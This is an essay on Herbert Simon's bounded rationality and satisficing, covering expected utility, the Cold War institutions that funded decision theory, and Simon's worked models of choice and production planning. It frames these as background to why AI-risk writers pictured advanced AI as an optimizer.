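# Herbert Simon's bounded rationality and the optimizer model in AI risk thinking

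## Optimizing, satisficing and the postwar study of rational choice

Bounded rationality is rational choice by an agent with limited information and limited computing power. The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) introduced the term in the 1950s. He objected to economists' habit of treating people as optimizers, agents who pick whichever option ranks highest by some measure. Simon held that real people cannot do this and instead search only until they find an option that is good enough. He called this satisficing. He also helped found artificial intelligence (AI), and he and his colleagues built some of the first AI programs on the same idea.

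Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, held that intelligent systems do not optimize. Yet the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, mostly pictured the dangerous machine as an optimizer of expected utility. Their work from the 2000s onward shaped research on AI alignment. They may have had reasons for setting Simon's view aside, or they may simply have picked up the optimizer model along with the mathematics they learned.

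### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If every euro matters equally to the bettor, the bet's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. With the same stakes but a two-thirds chance of losing, it is ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so a maximizer of expected utility prefers the even bet.

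Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that rational people choose this way. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved something that runs in the other direction, from preferences to numbers. Imagine a woman who can only tell us which of two gambles she prefers, and suppose that her preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
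- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportions does not reverse her preference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that we can then assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us find these numbers. If losing €10 has a utility of 0 and winning €20 has a utility of 1, we can vary the chance of winning until she finds the bet exactly as good as walking away with nothing. If that happens at 40 percent, walking away has a utility of 0.4 for her.

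The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences obey the axioms, and it does not establish whether people or machines are among them. Nor does it imply that an agent who obeys the axioms calculates expected utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, one can take utilities as basic and derive from them what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and treat utilities as a description of them.

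*VNM Theorem*, Abram Demski's entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, first states the theorem carefully, as a result about how preferences "must be representable". It then glosses the theorem as saying that rational decision making is best-average-case decision making. The gloss also assumes that a rational agent obeys the axioms, which people dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality calls one of them, completeness, "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and mathematicians have worked out theories without it since the 1960s. Demski was writing an encyclopedic entry about rational choice in general, though, so it is weak evidence of a view about machines.

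### A maximizer and a satisficer at the same table

Suppose someone offers a bettor five bets, one after another. Each bet could lose the bettor €10 or gain them €20, and only the odds differ.

| Order of offer | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | €0 |
| 2 | 2/5 | €2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | €5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | €10 |
| 5 | 3/5 | €8 |

A maximizer looks at all five bets and takes bet 4. A satisficer in Simon's sense begins with an aspiration level, a standard that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes. Suppose her standard is "at least an even chance of winning". She turns down bets 1 and 2, takes bet 3 without multiplying any probabilities by payoffs, and never sees bet 4. If the bets had come in another order, she might have taken a different one, while the maximizer would still have chosen bet 4. Her standard can also change. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making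 in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described aspirations as rising where good alternatives are plentiful and falling where they are scarce.

Later authors, especially in writing on AI, often use "satisficer" for an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility passes a threshold. With a threshold of €4, bets 3, 4 and 5 all qualify, and the definition does not determine which one the agent takes. This agent still has to calculate expected utilities, which Simon's satisficer avoids. Both kinds of satisficer accept less than the best, but an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the other.

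A maximizer can easily compare five bets, but a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through twenty cities has some 60 million billion routes to compare. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon used this problem to show that computing an optimum can be infeasible in practice even when a finite procedure for finding it exists. Cleverer algorithms have since found the shortest tour through far more cities without listing every route. His other example was chess, in which expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches of the immense tree of possible moves and stop when they find a move that looks good enough. Programs have since overtaken every human player, but they also choose their moves without having solved the game.

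In the lecture, Simon said that a modeler can either simplify the world until its optimum is computable, or keep more of the world and look for a satisfactory decision in it. He said neither approach is better in general, but he objected to a theory that entirely ignored the time and effort of deciding. Economics had been moving toward such a theory. Under Paul Samuelson's influence, economists had turned from how people reason to what they choose, which put the procedures of choice outside their theory. In the same postwar years, the American military was paying for such procedures.

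### RAND, Cowles and Carnegie

The RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, grew out of the Air Force's wish to keep scientists working on military problems after the Second World War. According to Fisher and Walker's *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, it began in December 1945 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The Air Force paid for its main research program. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* reports that the Ford Foundation supported the move to independence by lending money and guaranteeing a bank loan, which gave RAND $1 million in operating capital.

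The Air Force's 1946 statement of work called for "preferred" methods of air warfare. In about 1955 a speaker from RAND told an Air Force audience that RAND and the Air Force both used the word as economists do, to mean the method that does a given job most cheaply or yields the greatest capability for a given budget. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were consultants to RAND, and the mathematicians there developed game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They also tested the theory in experiments involving the mathematician John Nash, but the subjects did not act as it predicted (Takami 2019, *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation in Transforming Mathematical Economics*).

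In another experiment Simon liked to cite, subjects see a random sequence of two symbols, one of which appears 70 percent of the time, and have to predict the next symbol. Subjects who always named the more common symbol would be right 70 percent of the time. But nearly everyone looks for a pattern and names each symbol about as often as it occurs, and so is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists who had served as subjects at RAND.

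The Cowles Commission was a center for mathematical economics. The businessman Alfred Cowles, who wanted better economic forecasts, funded it in 1932, and it moved from Colorado to the University of Chicago in 1939. Its early specialty was statistics. Takami writes that Tjalling Koopmans turned it toward optimization when he became director in 1948. In January 1949 the commission and RAND agreed to work on the subject together, and a conference that year brought the commission's economists together with applied mathematicians. Three of the economists who went on to build the modern theory of general equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand in every market at once, later called the conference crucial to their work.

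William Larimer Mellon endowed Carnegie's Graduate School of Industrial Administration (GSIA), a business school in Pittsburgh, with $5 million in 1948. Simon, the economist William Cooper and the dean, George Leland Bach, designed its first curriculum around mathematics and the social science of organizations. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute of Technology* traces how military contracts funded much of the school's research. From 1949 the Air Force and the federal Bureau of the Budget paid for studies of planning inside firms, and in 1952 the Office of Naval Research began to fund a center for the planning and control of industrial operations.

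Klein's explanation of why the military wanted theories of choice starts with money. Congress was resisting military spending, yet the forces had to be ready to mobilize at short notice for a nuclear war, so they needed to plan both cheaply and fast. The Air Force's Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs), a group in the Pentagon, modeled the whole American economy for this purpose. Its chief mathematician, George Dantzig, had devised a method for linear programming, which finds the cheapest mix of activities that meets a set of fixed requirements.

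The Air Force had little use for a proof that a best plan existed. It needed numbers, and rules that people without mathematical training could apply. The computers of the late 1940s could not solve SCOOP's full problem, so its staff broke the problem into simpler pieces that they could compute in sequence. They accepted monthly plans for fuel, bombs and spare parts that they knew were less than optimal, several years before Simon published a formal theory of settling for such solutions.

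### Cold War rationality

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), the historians Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues call this enterprise "Cold War rationality" and describe it as a project, strongest in the two decades after 1945, of replacing reason with rules. Older writers on reason had made room for judgment, but the postwar theorists wanted a finite set of rules, preferably algorithms that a machine could carry out, and expected the same rules to apply to household quarrels and nuclear crises. In 1952 the RAND mathematician Merrill Flood had his three teenage children bid against each other for a babysitting job. The winning bid, ninety cents, was grossly irrational by the standards of game theory, and Flood compared the children's error with those of nations at war. Erickson and colleagues find a shared faith in rules among these theorists, but also serious disputes, including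 Simon's clash with the optimizing economists.

The University of Chicago Press, which published the book, advertises Cold War rationality as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical". According to the book, though, "optimizing" was the disputed part. Simon's satisficing rule, which stops a search at the first good-enough option, is as algorithmic as a rule for finding the best one.

The thesis explains less well why so many people found this conception of reason convincing. In *The historical contingency of rationality*, van Dongen (2014) grants that lavish military funding explains much of the appeal, but objects that game theory had very few practical successes. He suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the hawkish conclusions of its early proponents pleased the people in power. Neither funding nor politics would explain why the optimizer in particular outlasted its rivals, since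 the same patrons were paying for Simon's work.

Simon worked with all three institutions. He chaired the department of industrial management at GSIA, did Air Force-funded work with the Cowles Commission, and developed programs at RAND with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw that simulated human thinking, including chess playing. In 1956 he attended the Dartmouth College conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, and in 1978 he received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for his research on decision making in organizations. Whether he was a dissenter from the optimizers or one of them depends on how he used the military funding.

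### Argued for or inherited

It is easy to charge that a model was "merely assumed", so the charge needs a standard. A modeling choice counts here as argued for if its authors named an alternative, gave a reason against it that did not already assume their conclusion, and did so by the time they adopted the model. It counts as inherited if it came with the tools and definitions they took over.

Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* begins with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has stable preferences and the skill to calculate which course of action best satisfies them. Simon argued for replacing this figure because living creatures lack the information and computing capacity the role requires. A reader can accept that premise without having already decided whether to accept satisficing. Someone who rejects satisficers because they forgo expected utility,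 however, has already assumed that agents should maximize it, which is the point at issue.

RAND seems to have inherited its reading of the word "preferred" from economists. The speaker of 1955 adopted their meaning unchanged, without mentioning that an air force might prefer a plan that is good enough under many circumstances to one that is best under a single forecast. But a speech to officers is an unlikely place for such a discussion, and a colleague may have supplied it elsewhere. A single earlier document could overturn the conclusion that RAND inherited this reading.

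One generation may inherit a model from textbooks, and a later author may adopt the same model after weighing it against a rival. Someone may also adopt a model first and find a good argument for it later, but the argument does not change how that person came to adopt it. An inherited model may still be correct.

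## Simon's model of satisfactory choice, 1947–1957

Simon came to the theory of choice through public administration. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he studied how people inside organizations make decisions, with a central focus on the limits of their reasoning. He pictured three of these limits as a triangle. People are limited by the skills, habits and reflexes they no longer think about, by their values and their idea of what the job is for, and by knowing only some of the facts relevant to it. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a blog post that quotes the passage, nonetheless calls the book surprisingly positive about how rationally organizations collect information and make decisions.

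Readers disagree about whether the book already contains satisficing. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933–1947)*, dates the idea to the book and adds that Simon kept adjusting his definitions for decades. In his introductions to later editions, Simon himself read the book as describing a satisficer, but other readers have found a maximizer in it. Simon's wording in 1955 supports those readers, because he wrote that "economic man" and "his brother 'administrative man'" both needed fairly drastic revision, and administrative man was the figure from his own book. It seems safer to say that Simon set out the problem in the book and worked out his alternative about five years later.

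### The parts of the model

In the summer of 1952 Simon discussed the problem with Herbert Bohnert, Norman Dalkey, Gerald Thompson and Robert Wolfson, whom he credited with a large share of the result. He wrote up the work for RAND as paper P-365 (1953), then developed it at the Cowles Commission under a contract with the Office of Naval Research. He finished it with a Ford Foundation grant and published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1955. Both versions are titled *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

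Any theory of choice treats some things as under the chooser's control and others as given. Economists usually look for the givens in the environment, such as prices or budgets. Simon pointed out that some givens belong to the chooser. An animal's top speed restricts where it can go, and its calculating speed restricts which choices it can work out. He wanted a definition of rational choice that treated such internal limits as given.

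His model has these parts:

- A is the set of alternatives open to the chooser, and Å is the subset of them that she actually considers.
- S is the set of possible outcomes, and S<sub>a</sub> contains the outcomes that might follow if she chooses alternative a.
- V(s) is the payoff, the value she places on outcome s.
- P<sub>a</sub>(s) is the probability that s will follow if she chooses a. She may or may not know it.

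Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit the difference between A and Å with starting a line of economic research on "limited consideration", which is still active.

Take a vendor who has to order hot dogs before a ball game without knowing whether it will rain. The figures are invented.

| Order | Profit if it rains (chance 3/10) | Profit if it stays dry (chance 7/10) | Expected profit |
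|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 | $40 | $34 |
| Medium | $10 | $70 | $52 |
| Large | −$50 | $120 | $69 |

Simon set out three "classical" rules for a choice like this. Under the max-min rule, the vendor assumes that the worst will happen whatever she does, and picks the alternative whose worst payoff is highest:

max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>s in S<sub>a</sub></sub> V(s)

She places the small order, which earns at least $20. The expected-value rule is the one that the maximizer applied to the five bets:

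max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s in S<sub>a</sub></sub> V(s)P<sub>a</sub>(s)

That gives the large order. The certainty rule is for a chooser who knows which outcome each alternative will bring. The vendor would place the large order if she were sure of a dry day and the small one if she were sure of rain. She can also apply any of these rules to Å alone. If she doesn't consider the large order, the expected-value rule gives her the medium one.

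These rules are easy to apply with two kinds of weather and three orders. In general, though, the chooser has to foresee every outcome, attach a payoff to each, and rank all the payoffs consistently. The expected-value rule also requires knowing the probabilities. Simon's first empirical proposition was that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or can do it, in choices of any complexity.

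### Good enough in place of best

Simon's first simplification replaced the fine scale of payoffs with two or three grades. An outcome is satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0), or, in a game, a win (1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1). He called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level, a term from psychology. His example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory.

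Simon himself raised the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory prices, yet any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. He gave two replies. The seller may never have both offers at once, because buyers come one at a time and he has to answer each before he hears the next. Or money above the acceptable price may matter so little to him that two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, describe his preferences well enough. The first reply is much stronger, because few people are nearly indifferent to an extra $9,000 on a $16,000 house.

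With graded payoffs, the chooser first picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. Neither step uses probabilities. If the vendor wants at least $10 whatever the weather, the small and medium orders pass and the large one fails. An alternative that passes guarantees a satisfactory outcome, but there may be none or more than one.

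In the RAND paper Simon also listed rules for a chooser who keeps the finer scale of payoffs and sets a threshold k on it. She can require that every possible outcome be worth at least k. She can require only that the expected payoff reach k. Or she can require that the probability of a payoff below k stay under some limit. These standards let different orders through:

| Vendor's standard | Orders that pass |
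|---|---|
| At least $10 in any weather | Small, medium |
| Expected profit of at least $40 | Medium, large |
| No more than a 1/3 chance of losing money | Small, medium, large |

The bettor in the earlier example wanted at least an even chance of winning, a standard that limits the probability of a bad outcome.

By 1953, Simon had written down the rule that sets a threshold on expected payoff, which is nearly identical to the satisficer later common in writing on AI. He left it out of the 1955 article, along with the limit on the probability of a bad outcome, and gave no reason. One plausible reason is that both rules require probabilities, which he was trying to do without.

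### Finding out what leads where

So far the vendor has known what might follow from each order, but Simon also wanted to cover people who do not. At the extreme, as far as the chooser knows, any alternative might lead to any outcome. Finding out takes effort, and a maximizer has to decide how much effort is worthwhile.

Grading outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory shortens the chooser's search for information. She starts with a rough idea of which alternatives lead to which outcomes, picks out some clearly satisfactory outcomes, and gathers information only about the alternatives that seem to lead to them. She stops when she finds an alternative that leads only to those outcomes. She never has to estimate the value of further information, because with only two grades, nothing more she could learn would improve her choice.

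Simon thought that chess players work this way in the middle and end of a game. At the 20th move, White has in mind some positions ten moves later that are clearly won. She picks a move that leads to one of them if Black cooperates, then checks Black's other replies. If Black has a way out, she drops the move and tries another.

Simon roughly estimated how much his method reduces the search in chess. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, which works out to about 32 legal moves per turn. Simon tried his method on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

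Simon had tried only two positions, and they may have favored his method. The RAND paper calls them "combinations", which in chess are forcing sequences that leave the opponent few sensible replies. The method might have cut the tree much less in a quiet position. Simon did say that the saving depends on the game, since the method works only if a player can recognize a good share of the won positions as won. Chess programs soon put the method to a harder test.

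The RAND paper also uses the model to define terms that chess players need and game theorists found hard to define. A plan of attack is an alternative that leads to a set of positions the attacker regards as satisfactory. A player has the initiative when she thinks she has such a plan. Unlike a player who could calculate everything, she has analyzed the game only in part, so her opponent can defend himself by looking for the lines she misjudged.

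For the 1955 article, Simon added a comparison with linear programming. Planners who used it already distinguished feasible programs from the optimal one. A mobilization plan, for example, is feasible if it stays within the available work force and steel-making capacity, and optimal if it has the highest payoff of the feasible plans. Simon proposed treating "the payoff must exceed a given amount" as one more limit, like the limit on steel. The planner can then test for feasibility and stop, without checking whether a better plan exists. He thought this might be enough for all practical purposes, if someone could set the required payoff "reasonably".

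### Payoffs that do not compare

An optimizer has to rank every payoff against every other. "The classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples," Simon wrote. Someone choosing between jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no common measure for them. Economists usually supply one by assuming that she would give up a certain amount of salary for a certain improvement in climate.

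Simon represented the payoff as a vector of separate values, V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and so on, and gave each value its own aspiration level k<sub>i</sub>. A payoff is satisfactory if V<sub>i</sub> ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for every i. A woman who wants at least $5,000 a year and mild winters takes the first job that offers both, without having to decide how much a mild winter is worth in dollars.

Simon used the same device for group decisions. Each entry is then the payoff to one member, and a decision is satisfactory if every member can accept it. The device also covers uncertainty if the entries are the payoffs of the possible outcomes of a single choice. A choice that meets the same threshold in every entry then guarantees a minimum payoff, like the vendor's $10 in any weather. Simon argued that maximizing fails in all these cases because the chooser lacks a complete ordering of the payoffs.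 His rule does not require completeness, which is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

One drawback of the rule is that the jobseeker would turn down $50,000 a year in a town where the winters were slightly too cold. Someone willing to trade one good against another would take that job, and most people would probably agree with that choice. Simon allowed aspiration levels to change, but on his account they fall only after a search has gone badly, which would be too late for the jobseeker to accept this offer.

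### Stopping, and moving the standard

If several alternatives are good enough, the chooser in Simon's model takes the first one she finds. A chess player who sees a forced checkmate plays it without looking for another. Simon admitted that we could hardly predict which mate she would find, "for we have no theory that predicts the order" in which people examine alternatives. This is a serious gap in a theory of how people actually choose. The house sale avoids it only because the buyers determine the order of the offers.

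If nothing is good enough, the aspiration level falls. The vendor finds no acceptable order if she insists on $30 in any weather, but the small order becomes acceptable when she lowers her standard to $20. If the standard also rises after easy searches, there tends to be at least one acceptable alternative, but not very many. Simon called this a "vague principle" and said it could be made precise in several ways, but did not choose one.

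A disappointed chooser can also keep her standard and look for more alternatives, which enlarges Å. A more persistent chooser relies more on searching further and less on lowering her standard. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), which turns the article into an algorithm, treats this wider search as a separate component.

Simon gave students and friends the "hot-dog stand" problem, a puzzle by the economist Franco Modigliani in which the payoff depends heavily on an uncertain event. They disliked the alternative that could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. But they were also extremely reluctant to keep to the alternatives in the puzzle, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event. An experimenter who recorded only which of the listed options a subject picked would miss these attempts.

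In 1955 Simon described how a chooser who knew the value of what she might find and the cost of finding it could calculate the best amount of searching. His "central argument", he wrote, was that the organism does not in general know these costs and has no weights for comparing the parts of a mixed payoff. Economists later replied that satisficing is simply optimizing with search costs included, which is the calculation Simon had already described.

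### Selling a house

In an appendix to the 1955 article, Simon worked out how an optimizer would set the standard that a satisficer merely adopts. In his example, a man selling a house sets an acceptance price each day. If the day's highest offer is above that price, he sells. Otherwise, he waits and sets a new price the next day. Simon asked which acceptance prices give the highest expected sale price.

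The seller should set each day's acceptance price equal to what he can expect to get if he does not sell that day and sets his prices optimally from then on. If there is a last day on which the house is certain to sell, he can calculate these prices by working backward from that day. Simon noted that D. A. Darling and W. M. Kincaid seemed to have independently found the same equation for the acceptance price.

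Suppose that he gets one offer a day for three days, that each is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that he has to take the last one.

- On day 3 he takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average.
- On day 2 he should therefore accept anything above $15,000. Half the time he gets such an offer, worth $17,500 on average, and half the time he waits for an average of $15,000. From day 2 onward he can expect ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250.
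- On day 1 he should therefore accept anything above $16,250. He gets such an offer with probability 0.375, and it is worth $18,125 on average. In all he can expect 0.375 × 18,125 + 0.625 × 16,250, or about $16,953.

A simpler seller picks one acceptance price and keeps it for the first two days.

| Acceptance price, day 1 | Acceptance price, day 2 | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $16,250 (optimal) | $15,000 (optimal) | $16,953 |
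| $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,920 |
| $19,000 | $19,000 | $15,855 |
| $11,000 | $11,000 | $15,495 |
| Takes the first offer | – | $15,000 |

With a fixed price of $16,000, the seller loses only $33 by not optimizing. With $19,000, he loses about $1,100, because he usually ends up with whatever offer comes on the last day. So a satisficer can do almost as well as an optimizer, but only if his standard is about right. Simon attached the same condition to the planner's required payoff.

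The optimizing seller calculates an acceptance price and then only has to compare each offer with it. To calculate that price, he needs what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on every later day. Simon's satisficing seller lacks this information and calculates no probabilities. He assumes some price at which he can certainly sell by a final date, starts with a high acceptance price, and adjusts it up or down as he watches the offers, until one is acceptable. Over three days he would learn very little this way, and if he began at $19,000 he might not lower his price in time. He would have a much better chance of finding a sensible price if offers arrived for months.

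Both sellers accept the first offer above a certain price, and both may lower that price over time. The optimizer lowers his from $16,250 to $15,000 because he has fewer chances left, while the satisficer lowers his because the offers have disappointed him. Someone who watched a single sale could not tell which kind of seller had made it. The two sellers use different methods to set their prices, and those methods require different knowledge.

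### A creature looking for food

The 1955 article was about the chooser, and Simon promised a sequel about the environment. He published it in *Psychological Review* in 1956 as *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. He observed that economists assume a far more complicated choosing mechanism than psychologists do when they study learning. In the few situations where the two groups' predictions had been compared, the psychologists' theories had done rather better. He asked how simple a mechanism could be and still account for the broad features of adaptive behavior. In this paper he introduced "satisfice," usually explained as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice," writing that "organisms adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize.'"

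Simon modeled a creature that wanders through a maze of branching paths, with food at a few random branch points. The creature can see a few steps ahead. When it is hungry, it explores at random until it sees food, then goes straight there. It does not compare routes or plan. Its chance of survival depends on the share p of points with food, the number d of paths leaving each point, the number v of steps ahead it can see, and how long it can go without eating. Each step brings d<sup>v</sup> new points into view, and the probability that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power d<sup>v</sup>.

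A year later Simon turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which he reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms. Each room has four or five exits with glass doors that he can pass through in only one direction. He can see five or six doors ahead through the glass. He takes almost ten minutes to cross a room. A few rooms have a table with a meal on it. Hugo usually eats no more than twice a day and spends about three hours a day looking for food. He has only once had to search for four hours before he saw a table.

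Simon did not say how rare the dining rooms were, but a rate of one room in 4,000 fits his figures well. Each room has four exits and Hugo can see five rooms ahead, so each move brings 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 new rooms into sight. The probability that none of them has a table is about 0.77. On average he sees a table after 4.4 rooms, or 44 minutes, and then needs about 50 minutes to reach it, so two meals take him a little over three hours. The probability that he would walk for eight hours without seeing a table is about one in 200,000.

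If Hugo could see only one room ahead, each move would show him four new rooms instead of 1,024. He would have to cross about 1,000 rooms to find a meal, which means walking day and night for a week. He needs no cleverness to live comfortably, because the doors are glass and the castle has enough food. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the 1956 model, also shows how much vision and direct movement matter where food is scarce.

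The model proves that a very simple creature can survive in a suitable environment, though the same creature would starve in a poorer one. It is not evidence that real animals search this way. Simon valued the model partly because the creature could meet several needs, each at a satisfactory level, without what he called "superhuman powers of intelligence and computation". His story about Hugo adds a rising aspiration level. One day Hugo passes up a table with dark rye because he has thought of white French bread, and later he comes to like ripe olives too. His searches grow longer, and Simon hints at trouble ahead.

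### Description and advice

Neither paper uses the phrase "bounded rationality". In 1955 Simon wrote of "limited" and "approximate" rationality. Giarlotta and Petralia note that he first used the term "bounded rationality" in *Models of Man* (1957), a collection of his mathematical essays. According to *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an annotated reading list, the papers of 1955 and 1956 became chapters 14 and 15 of the book. Simon's principle of bounded rationality was that the human mind can handle only very small problems compared with those it would have to solve to behave with objective rationality in the real world.

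This is a claim about how people are, and in the 1955 article Simon had little evidence for its details. He relied on introspection, common experience and what he called "casual empiricism", which included the friends with the hot-dog problem and the two chess positions. He left to others the "formidable" task of finding out when, and how far, people use his simplifications. He also admitted that he could not rule out that the unconscious decides better than the conscious mind, in which case people might be optimizing without noticing. He did not claim that it does, though Giarlotta and Petralia treat the remark as a conjecture that unconscious choosers do better. He argued mostly that nobody had shown that people carry out the classical calculations, so it was reasonable to look for something simpler.

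Simon also claimed that a limited chooser could learn from the model how to choose. He wrote in the RAND paper that definitions of this kind might have "normative as well as descriptive value", and used computers as his example. The definitions might suggest ways to choose rationally in areas far beyond the capacity of any existing or prospective machine, and ways to design computers that did better on the parts of an intelligence test where current ones would look like morons. Simon was thus proposing the idea for machines in 1953, three years before the Dartmouth conference.

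Simon used "normative" for two things that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. A normative theory sets the standard for judging a decision, while a prescriptive theory recommends what someone with particular abilities should do in light of that standard. For example, Peano's axioms define correct addition, but nobody would prescribe them to a child who wants to get better at sums. Most of Simon's advice is prescriptive. He granted that people's shortcuts might not be the best available even to minds as limited as theirs. He also distinguished how a creature should act within its limits from how to raise those limits so that it could act more rationally "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model".

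Simon's model does not imply that a satisfactory option is better than the best one when the best can be found. The hot-dog vendor, with three possible orders and a reliable forecast, can calculate which order is best. Faster computers can do larger calculations, so Simon's case for machines that satisfice depends on those machines still facing problems too large for them to optimize.

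## Simon's military-funded work on optimal planning, 1949–1960

While Simon was writing about choosers who cannot optimize, he was working out optimal production plans under Air Force and Navy contracts. In 1955 he published both *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* and, with two colleagues, a method of running a factory that they said could claim to be "the best possible". Historians disagree about whether he dissented from Cold War rationality or helped to build it. The answer depends on which part of it we mean. The contract work shows that he objected in part to its reliance on optimization, but not to its formal rules or military patrons.

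### Planning for the Air Force

In 1949, GSIA received a three-year grant from Project SCOOP and the Bureau of the Budget, and Cooper directed the research. The Carnegie group was to find out how individual firms adjust to changes in orders, prices or financing, and eventually to connect those firms to SCOOP's wartime plans. Klein writes in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that Cooper assured the Air Force the research would not be complete until practicing administrators could understand and use it. The group called this the "handbook stage".

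Cooper and the mathematician Abraham Charnes worked with Bob Mellon, an engineer at Gulf Oil's Philadelphia refinery, and used linear programming to find the best way to blend aviation gasoline. Dantzig's procedure moves from one feasible plan to a better one until no improvement is possible. Some of the refinery's calculations got stuck, however, and only a trained mathematician could safely continue them. In 1952 Charnes published a general method for handling such cases, which made the calculations a mechanical routine. He and Cooper eventually advised more than 100 companies and government agencies.

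Simon and Charles Holt, an engineer turned economist, borrowed from control engineering instead. A thermostat compares the temperature of the house with a target and turns on the furnace when the house is too cold, without forecasting the weather. Engineers call such a device a servomechanism, and they built servomechanisms to aim guns during the Second World War. A factory manager could work the same way, producing more whenever inventory fell below a target. But if the extra goods arrived after demand had dropped, the manager might cut production too far and set off a series of swings.

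In a comment published in 1955, Cooper and Simon contrasted "rational" behavior, which always seeks the optimal position, with "adaptive" behavior, which adjusts to events as they occur without first assigning them probabilities. But Simon was still looking for optima. For the White Motor Company's truck assembly plant, he and Holt sought the feedback rules that would minimize the costs of manufacturing and holding inventory.

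Wartime engineers had simplified their calculations with Laplace transforms, which turn certain differential equations into algebra. Simon started with this technique, which he could carry out, and worked back to what a firm's costs would have to look like for it to yield the optimal plan. He found that they would have to be quadratic, meaning that the cost of missing a target grows with the square of the miss.

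### The paint factory

The Office of Naval Research's project at GSIA began in the fall of 1952, and the group moved its unfinished Air Force studies into that project when SCOOP closed in 1953. Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, was cutting the military budget and wanted no program that looked like planning the American economy.

The researchers interviewed managers at 15 companies and chose the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company's paint factory in Springdale. The factory made about 500 types of paint in various can sizes, which came to some 1,500 regular items, and supplied 27 warehouses and stores. Sales of most items varied widely with the season. Every month the managers had to set total production and the size of the work force without knowing what customers would order. If they kept both constant, paint would pile up in slow months and run out in busy ones. If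 they followed every change in orders, they would have to pay for overtime, hiring and layoffs.

The team wanted the rule that would give the lowest total cost over many months. This was hard to calculate because each month's production affects the next month's inventory and therefore the next decision. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, had devised a method called dynamic programming for breaking such problems into stages. But the calculations could still be far too long for a factory, and in 1955 Carnegie itself had no working electronic computer.

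Holt, Simon and Modigliani therefore approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function. A stripped-down example with invented numbers shows what they gained. Suppose that changing production from last month's rate costs the square of the change, and that missing demand costs three times the square of the miss. If the factory made 80 units last month and expects orders for 100, the cost of making P units is

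(P − 80)² + 3(P − 100)²

This is lowest when P = ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 100 = 95. The rule is linear, meaning that the weights of ¼ and ¾ stay the same when last month's production or the expected orders change, so the manager only has to multiply and add.

The factory's real rules weighed the current inventory, the current work force and the orders expected in each of the next twelve months. Holt (1960), in *Forecasting Requirements from the Business Standpoint*, printed them in full. They imply the following responses when the manager raises a forecast by 100 units:

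| Forecast raised | Change in this month's production | Change in this month's work force |
|---|---|---|
| This month's orders | +46 units | +1.0 workers |
| Orders two months later | +11 units | +0.7 workers |
| Orders four months later | +1 unit | +0.4 workers |

Production follows short-term changes in orders, while employment follows average orders over a longer period, so the factory does not hire people for a brief peak and then lay them off.

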